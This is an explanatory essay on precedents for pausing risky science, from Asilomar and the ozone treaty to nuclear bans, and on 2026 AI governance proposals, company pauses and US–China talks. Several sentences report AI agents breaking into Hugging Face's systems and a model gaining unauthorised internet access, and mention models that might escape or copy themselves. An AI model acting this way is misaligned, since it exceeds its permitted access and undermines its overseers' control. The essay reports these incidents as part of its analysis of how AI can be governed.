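In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected that the bacteria might escape. Two years later other researchers found an easier way to join DNA from different species, so many more laboratories could soon do similar experiments. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in Science asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

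Nobody could enforce the request, yet as far as anyone knows scientists complied. It helped that few laboratories had the skills, no company had a product at stake, and the planned meeting gave people reason to expect a short halt. Some of the scientists who signed the letter were also giving up experiments of their own.

About 140 people, nearly all biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some thought formal restrictions unnecessary, including James Watson, who had signed the letter. On the third evening a group of lawyers warned that an infected technician might sue, and several participants later thought the warning had done a lot to bring agreement.

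The scientists agreed to match the containment of each experiment to its estimated risk. Low-risk work needed little more than good laboratory practice. Riskier work needed physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets, and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. If one bacterium in 1,000 escaped and one in 100 million could survive outside, only one in 100 billion would do both, provided the two barriers failed independently. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment then available.

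The NIH based its guidelines of June 1976 on this scheme. A university that broke them could lose its federal grants. In 1981 the NIH cut the funding of Martin Cline, a Californian doctor who had tried gene therapy on patients abroad without approval.

### Cambridge makes its own rules

On the evening the NIH announced its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on recombinant DNA. Harvard was planning a laboratory for the riskier experiments. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Vellucci argued that everyone in the city would have to live with the results, so the debate belonged in public. The council asked for a temporary halt to the riskier work and appointed the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a heating-oil dealer, and none of them worked with recombinant DNA. If the board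 could not agree on rules the council would accept, the city might ban the research.

The board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976. Harvard and MIT scientists explained their experiments, and opponents and supporters debated the safety rules. The board recommended letting the work go ahead with more precautions than the NIH required, including a city biohazards committee and regular inspections. The council passed these precautions into law in February 1977.

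Scientists who feared that lay people would panic were wrong, at least in Cambridge. Citizens' groups in Ann Arbor, Princeton and several other university towns also worked out local rules. But the Cambridge board had an easier job than an AI board would have now, because it began with detailed federal guidelines and only had to decide whether they were strict enough.

The Cambridge law was also clear on four points that are useful for judging any promise of restraint. The council could refuse to allow an experiment, and the biohazards committee checked what laboratories were doing. Breaking the rules was illegal, and the rules applied to rival laboratories too, including private companies. They applied only within the city, however, so a scientist who disliked them could still move to Boston.

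### What Asilomar left out

The organisers of the Asilomar conference limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. A treaty banning biological weapons was about to come into force, but there was nothing comparable for human genetics. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible within four days. It also let the people who wanted to do the research decide which of its dangers to consider.

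Critics objected that the public had no part in the decision. Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists, wanted technicians and others who would be exposed to the bacteria to have a say. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

Another gap in the NIH guidelines was that they bound only institutions that took NIH money. Genentech, one of the first companies to use recombinant DNA, had started two months before the guidelines came out. Most companies said they would comply, but they were free not to. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the rules to everyone. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

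Watson and others later made the opposite criticism, that the alarm had been a mistake. The feared epidemic never came, and by the early 1980s the NIH had exempted most experiments from its strictest rules. The containment may have prevented some accidents, but decades of safe work under looser rules suggest that the original fears were excessive. Even so, the caution did little harm. It delayed most experiments by a few months and some by a few years, and officials could relax the rules as the evidence came in. Caution about AI would be a far greater burden on companies, and too little caution might leave nobody able to tighten the rules.

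### Pausing research by cutting off its money

Biologists tried another voluntary halt in January 2012, after a Dutch team and an American team altered a bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets. Flu researchers stopped such experiments for a year, then decided on their own to resume them.

The argument resumed in 2014 after accidents at federal laboratories, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to anthrax. One group of scientists wanted to curtail experiments that make dangerous pathogens more transmissible until someone had weighed the risks against the benefits. Another group replied that laboratories could do this work safely and that it helped the world prepare for pandemics. The groups disagreed most about whether safer methods could supply the same knowledge, because if so, even a small chance of starting a pandemic would be hard to justify.

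That October the White House stopped new federal funding for such work on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began sending the riskiest proposals to a review panel before funding them.

The panel could say no, but outsiders could not see how it made its decisions. In 2018 it approved new work by the two teams whose experiments had started the dispute, and the public learned of this the next year from a news report in Science. The NIH chose which proposals to send to the panel, and sent very few in the first few years. Neither the pause nor the panel covered research that used only private or foreign money.

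In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before it took effect. His order paused federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind, and institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. He also asked for a plan to cover privately funded work. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy and missed the deadline.

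Companies that sell made-to-order DNA have the same problem with rivals. Since 2009 a group of them, whose members make up most of the market, has screened orders and customers for signs of danger. But customers they turn away can try a company that doesn't screen. In 2024 the Biden administration told federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, which would have given sellers a commercial reason to do so. Trump's order sent that rule back for revision too. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making screening a legal requirement.

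### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science against creating "mirror" bacteria, which nobody could yet do. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. The scientists feared that immune systems might fail to recognise it. They said that nobody should create one unless new evidence showed that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for the attempt. Some of them had been working towards mirror life, and one, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had already abandoned her project.

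Conferences in Paris, Manchester and Singapore discussed the warning in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium. Scientists have not agreed on how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell, since some of the early steps could also help in making medicines. By the end of 2025, no government had made it illegal to create a mirror cell.

This is as weak as the 1974 letter on the four questions. It may still work, because nobody was making money from mirror bacteria and the scientists thought the first one was at least ten years away.

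### The employees' letter

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies made their own collective appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By late that month 1,171 had signed it, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make the technology advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of that work.

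Berg and his colleagues had asked for a halt and begun one. The AI employees asked for the means to slow down later, and signing their letter did not stop any work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised this approach as a way to get people with different views to sign. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one signatory, Danny Sawyer of Google, even thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan made in advance would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. The youth group Encode helped to organise the letter.

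OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' letter, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Their support required little of them, because the employees had addressed their request to the government. The letter may be most useful as evidence, since a politician who hears that only outsiders worry about losing control of AI can now point to more than a thousand people who build it.

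### Promises that companies can rewrite

AI companies have published voluntary safety frameworks since 2023. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards a company must have before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. The company usually writes the tests, runs them and decides whether the model has passed.

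Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It included a promise to pause if a model's abilities exceeded what the company's safeguards could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had reason to fear losing ground to less careful rivals, but the promise was supposed to hold despite competition, and Anthropic could drop it without anyone else's approval.

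California's attorney general can now enforce these frameworks under SB 53. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for that law alongside its own policy. He takes this as a sign that companies can submit one document to satisfy a regulator and follow another in practice.

Companies stopped some work in 2026. In August, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got unauthorised internet access, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. These pauses show that a company can stop when it is alarmed enough, but not that it would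 stop for as long as an outsider would want, because each company chose when to begin and how much improvement it needed before restarting.

On 30 November, Amodei announced another delay at Anthropic, this time not in response to an accident. The company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models.

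Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author still believes the company delayed something, because the prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. So the best outside check on a safety measure was a law meant to protect investors. The author also notes that Anthropic will decide which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

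The six-week delay may matter more to Anthropic's rivals than to public safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous AI by only two or three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of its length, because research on better methods continues and makes up most of the lost time. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments were still running but thought they would make up only part of the delay. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, and his figure comes from the group's own model. He thinks it is slightly too low. The exact number deserves little trust, but his reasoning is a good argument for asking what work a company continues during a pause.

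### Inspectors and a White House accord

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in September 2026, argued that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In it, Amodei committed Anthropic to taking in "embedded evaluators", outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI made the same commitment. The idea resembles bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks.

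By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Mowshowitz reports that neither company had given them everything an employee would see, partly because both wanted to protect trade secrets. Even with full access, an evaluator who found something alarming at an AI company could not report it to an authority with the power to punish the company, as a bank examiner can.

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: controls on the models themselves, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board. This design is sensible for catching honest mistakes, because each layer can find what the previous one missed. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could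 pass audits of very different quality.

The accord also creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Campaigners can still use the accord, because a company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to tell Congress that audits are impossible.

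### Two proposals on one day

Company leaders had been moving towards regulation for months. In July Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei each published a plan. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), all three wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about how much power the US government should have. That disagreement was even clearer on 30 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other.

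In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a federal law requiring frontier companies to assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. The early assessments are needed because a model can escape or help build its successor before any customer sees it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. Regulators could block a release or stop training. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that states could set stricter rules and that complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

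OpenAI's proposal is looser. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control of even an AI system that shares human values if they could no longer understand it. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

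OpenAI suggests using perplexity, along with other tests, to set the limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. It is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave one word a probability of 1/4 and the next a probability of 1/16, the geometric mean is 1/8 and the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing between eight equally likely words.

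A numerical limit is harder to dispute than a company's opinion of its own model, but this one has serious weaknesses. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI has promised to publish its scores, but they come from its own code and outsiders can't verify them.

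The table applies the four questions to the Cambridge law, the pathogen funding pause and the main AI arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can say no | Who checks | What happens on breach | Are rivals bound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge ordinance, 1977 | City council | City biohazards committee | Penalties under city law | Yes, inside the city |
| Pathogen funding pause, 2014–17 | Federal government | Funding agencies | Loss of federal money | Only if federally funded |
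| Company frameworks and pauses | The company | Mostly the company | Bad publicity; fines in some states | No |
| White House accord, 2026 | The company | An outside auditor, with no common standard | No legal penalty | Six signatories, voluntarily |
| Anthropic's proposed law | A government agency | Government or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Regulators could block the model | Yes, frontier companies under US law |
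| OpenAI's proposed standards | Not settled | Not stated | Not stated | Only companies that agree |

Anthropic's proposal is the only AI entry with answers like Cambridge's, and it is not yet law. It also leaves out the ability levels at which a regulator should step in, which may be the hardest part to write. OpenAI explains well why rivals must be bound. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing what standards other companies follow. But its answer is another agreement between companies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI doesn't say where the first limit should be. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

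Lifland supports most of Amodei's testing and inspection rules but thinks the plan is too weak. By his group's estimate, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. He believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic law could not be enough. He would pause now and use the time to negotiate with China. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states might build superintelligence first and that careful companies can make the risks very small. Their main disagreement, which inspections cannot settle, is about how close anyone is to knowing how to build such a system safely.

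Senator Kennedy's objection to Asilomar also applies to AI. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of five leading developers and finds many proposals but no clear rules. It calls for governance that includes people outside the industry. Altman has said that society must decide how much smarter than people AI should become, but OpenAI's plan leaves the limits to the companies. Amodei would give the decision to a government agency, which at least answers to elected politicians. Pull the Plug's demand for citizens' assemblies with legal force is the closest equivalent to the Cambridge board in the AI debate, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has taken it up.

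## Building international norms and treaties

A national law can bind the AI companies in one country, but a model trained elsewhere may be just as dangerous. Campaigners who want to slow AI everywhere need governments to agree on what is unacceptable and what each will do about it. Governments have done this for chemicals that destroy ozone and, less completely, for biological weapons and nuclear tests.

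### How an idea becomes an international rule

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described a life cycle for international norms. First, a few committed people, whom they called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a widely accepted practice is wrong. Many norms never reach a tipping point, but if enough governments agree to one, others join partly to protect their reputations. In the last stage, officials and soldiers follow the norm out of habit and hardly anyone argues about it.

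Finnemore and Sikkink thought the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have accepted a norm. That would be about 64 of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN). They added that some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A ban on landmines, for example, needs some of the countries that make and use them. For frontier AI, the critical states are the United States and China, and 64 other governments could not make up for their absence.

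In 1992 Peter Haas, another political scientist, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Officials who don't understand a new problem turn to these experts, and may give some of them government jobs. Members of an epistemic community can check each other's evidence, whereas an advocacy coalition can include people without relevant expertise, such as clergy and celebrities.

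### The ozone treaty

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning about CFCs. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these chemicals down, so over many years they drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes skin cancer.

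Sales of spray cans fell in the United States before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. Roughly half the CFCs Americans used were in spray cans, and shoppers could easily buy a roll-on deodorant instead. In 1975 the manufacturer SC Johnson announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays, and Oregon passed a ban. The National Academy of Sciences supported the basic theory that CFCs deplete ozone in 1976, and federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them.

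World production of the two main CFCs fell from 1974 to 1982, then rose again as companies used more of them in refrigeration, foam and electronics. Diplomats meanwhile disagreed about what to limit. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which they had largely adopted already. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity like the one it already had, which required no immediate cuts because its factories had capacity to spare. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised only to do research, share information and keep talking.

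Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1970s. The diplomats officially left this ozone hole out of their negotiations because nobody had proved that CFCs caused it. Scientists announced the strongest evidence, from research flights over Antarctica, two weeks after governments signed the treaty.

In 1986, American manufacturers accepted international limits on CFCs, partly because of NRDC's lawsuit against the EPA. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required richer countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent and, by the late 1990s, by half.

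The negotiators also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, so a country that stayed out to attract factories would lose most of its customers. The treaty could take effect only after countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members could later vote for deeper cuts without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, still opposed drastic cuts in early March 1988, when its chairman wrote to three senators. Eleven days later a panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too. By the end of the month DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was developing substitutes.

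The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out because they did not want to pay for a problem that rich countries had caused. At a meeting in 1990, the members set up a fund to help poorer countries change their factories. It started with $160 million for three years, and the members promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both soon did. The members also agreed to end the use of the main CFCs by 2000 instead of halving it. By 2009 every UN member had ratified the treaty. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

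The ozone treaty passed through all of Finnemore and Sikkink's stages. Haas credited the treaty to atmospheric scientists and their allies in government agencies. Karen Litfin, who also studied the negotiations, thought he gave scientific agreement too much credit. Scientific models had failed to predict the ozone hole, and she thought the shock of the hole made caution persuasive. Litfin's account fits the timing of the treaty better, although officials could hardly have made sense of the hole without eleven years of earlier research on CFCs.

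The ozone case gives AI campaigners a reason to accept a weak first agreement. The Vienna Convention required no cuts in CFC use, and countries agreed to a full phase-out only five years later. But the convention alone didn't reduce CFC use, and during those five years scientists discovered the ozone hole and the largest CFC manufacturer dropped its opposition to regulation.

### Germ weapons and the missing inspectors

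The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson spent the summer of 1963 at the American arms control agency and visited Fort Detrick, the army's centre for biological weapons. An officer told him that germ weapons would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to give up germ weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries a cheap way to destroy a city.

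In 1967 Meselson and his colleagues delivered a petition asking President Johnson to review chemical and biological weapons policy, with signatures they had collected from about 5,000 scientists. Two years later Meselson sent papers on the subject to Henry Kissinger, who had known him at Harvard and was now President Nixon's national security adviser. On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and do only defensive research.

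Meselson's access and his argument both helped, but Nixon also had little to lose. Thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve-gas test site in Utah, protesters were condemning the use of chemicals in Vietnam, and the defence secretary had asked for a review. Many officials doubted that germ weapons would be useful in a war. Nixon reportedly told a speechwriter that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

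Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons, and governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It took effect in 1975. The convention bans developing, making and stockpiling these weapons but does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to write the convention and then secretly expanded its own programme. From about 1974 an organisation called Biopreparat, which was supposed to make medicines, developed germ weapons for the military. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which Meselson at first found plausible. The team he led to the city in 1992 later showed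 that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted its existence in 1992.

Nearly every country now belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, and no government openly claims to have biological weapons. By Finnemore and Sikkink's account, the norm against these weapons is very successful. But a government can accept a norm in public, even out of concern for its reputation, and break it in secret. Negotiators spent years on a plan for inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001. American officials said inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of honest laboratories and drug companies. AI companies could make the same objection to inspections of their work.

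### A ban without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in 2007. Its founders, many of them doctors, modelled it on the landmine campaign. Nuclear diplomacy had long focused on deterrence, where the nuclear powers had the most recognised experts. ICAN and friendly governments talked instead about burns, radiation and famine, subjects on which doctors and the Red Cross could speak with more authority. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, the Red Cross explained that no country could adequately help the victims of a nuclear explosion.

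On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed countries stayed away, as did nearly all of America's allies. The treaty bans members from making, having, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty took effect in January 2021.

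Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. By then 75 countries had ratified it and another 26 had signed, but all nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the meeting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). More than a third of the world's countries have ratified the treaty, but none of the states whose weapons it bans have done so. The negotiators had let it take effect after any 50 ratifications, whereas the ozone treaty weighted each country's ratification by the amount of chemicals it used.

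Critics say the treaty hasn't removed a single warhead. They also fear it draws attention away from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which the five largest nuclear powers have joined. Members reply that the two treaties complement each other, as VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports. Supporters also argue that a ban shames countries and companies outside it. In 2018, for example, the large Dutch pension fund ABP decided to sell its investments in nuclear weapons makers, although the Netherlands had voted against the treaty.

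Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters that the 2026 conference had influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into how it treated veterans of its nuclear tests, and France had widened compensation for victims of its own. The timing is at best weak evidence for her claim, and both steps concern past tests rather than present weapons. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the world's nuclear arsenal is expected to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026).

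The landmine ban that inspired ICAN is mixed evidence for ICAN's theory. The United States never joined but largely stopped using anti-personnel mines. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the ban because they feared a Russian attack.

An AI ban signed by 75 countries that have no frontier developers would be in a worse position than a nuclear weapons ban without the nuclear powers. Nuclear powers can keep their weapons for decades without using them, which gives a norm time to spread. AI companies are trying to build the thing campaigners want to prohibit, and a norm that spreads after they succeed would be too late.

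### The partial test ban

The main powers joined the 1963 test ban but gave up only some of their tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated a full ban. This informal moratorium had no inspectors and lasted until September 1961. The Soviet Union then suddenly resumed testing and carried out more than fifty tests in about two months. It had evidently prepared for them during the pause.

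Negotiators of the Partial Test Ban Treaty could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which instruments at the time could not always distinguish from small earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, while Khrushchev offered at most three. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. Tests in the air spread radioactive material across borders, so each side could detect the other's without inspections. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980.

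The treaty ended most of the fallout that had alarmed parents, and much of the public pressure ended with it. According to the historian Paul Boyer, 64 per cent of Americans called nuclear war the nation's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16 per cent did in 1964. Many of the remaining campaigners soon turned to opposing the Vietnam War. Large protests against nuclear weapons didn't return to the United States until the freeze campaign, almost twenty years later.

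A treaty on AI could have the same problem. Governments might ban only the largest training runs, because those are the easiest to detect, and leave companies free to look for better methods that need fewer chips. If voters then thought the problem was solved, campaigners would find it harder to win the remaining restrictions. A partial deal can still be worth making, since the 1963 treaty reduced a real harm, but this risk is a reason to include a date for the next negotiation in the first agreement.

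### AI red lines and the UN

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out in September 2025, during the UN's annual gathering of leaders. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and AI researchers. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, and to enforce those bans. The signatories suggested examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting systems copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. In early December 2026, no such agreement appeared close.

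Governments have made the most progress on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. The American and Chinese presidents said in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use them, and Britain and France had already made similar promises. At the 2026 review conference, members of the nuclear ban treaty asked all nuclear-armed states to ensure such control. This may be the first AI norm to become generally accepted. Like Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, it requires leaders to give up something few of them want, in this case the option of leaving the decision to a machine.

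The UN has also tried to create something like an epistemic community. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on what AI can do and what risks it brings, though not on military uses or on which policies to adopt. It also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments were to meet in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against.

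The panel has recognised expertise, but its members share fewer beliefs than Haas's definition requires. Ozone scientists disagreed about how much ozone the world would lose, but they largely agreed on the mechanism and could test it by measuring the air. AI experts disagree about whether the feared catastrophe can happen at all, and they can't settle that in advance by measurement. The panel may narrow the disagreement, for instance by agreeing on which test results would count as a warning.

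### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first AI dialogue held as part of the two countries' trade talks, in New York, according to Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. During Xi Jinping's state visit that month, the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. In the announcements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American text is about "Super Intelligence" and has the next exchange due by November, while the Chinese text is about AI and has it due in November.

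The same article compares the channel to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963, a few weeks before the test ban. The hotline gave leaders a way to explain an accident before the other side mistook it for an attack, but it didn't limit anyone's weapons. The AI channel is much vaguer. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that nobody has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. It is unclear, for example, whether the United States would have had to tell China about the break-in at Hugging Face.

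In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round of talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

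The formal exchange was due on 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*). It is unclear whether it took place or what it produced. The definite results of the autumn were a promise of a channel, one official's account of a spoken understanding, and a pledge in the Chinese summary of the summit to cooperate more.

Neither country was preparing to slow down. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries. Bessent argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He then told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen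 that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Xi is more willing to talk about global rules, but his proposals would not help a pause. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes his plans to spread open-source AI to developing countries, and no treaty can recall a model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

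Because trade officials run the dialogue, it could also suffer when trade relations worsen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. But both presidents listen to these officials, which isn't true of most AI experts.

A modest next step might be to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, as Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Bessent's plan to compare testing methods is close to this. But sharing such methods may be difficult. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's research on American attempts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Sharing a test for whether a model can break into a power grid would likewise reveal something about how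 to do it.

### Proposed treaties

Some proposed treaties go much further. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and deny advanced chips to countries that stayed out. The plan is structured much like the ozone treaty, with shared benefits in place of the fund and a chip embargo in place of the ban on trade with non-members.

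The embargo is the weak part, because the United States already uses chip controls to hold China back as a rival, whereas the ozone treaty's members paid China to join. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they were still allowed to buy, as they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were many years behind. If he is right, the United States can still offer access to chips in return for joining a treaty, but the offer loses value each year.

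Critics also worry that a club of advanced countries would lock in its members' advantage. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan partly for this reason. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think the NPT, by contrast, became possible once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others getting the bomb. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers likewise share an idea of what stability would look like.

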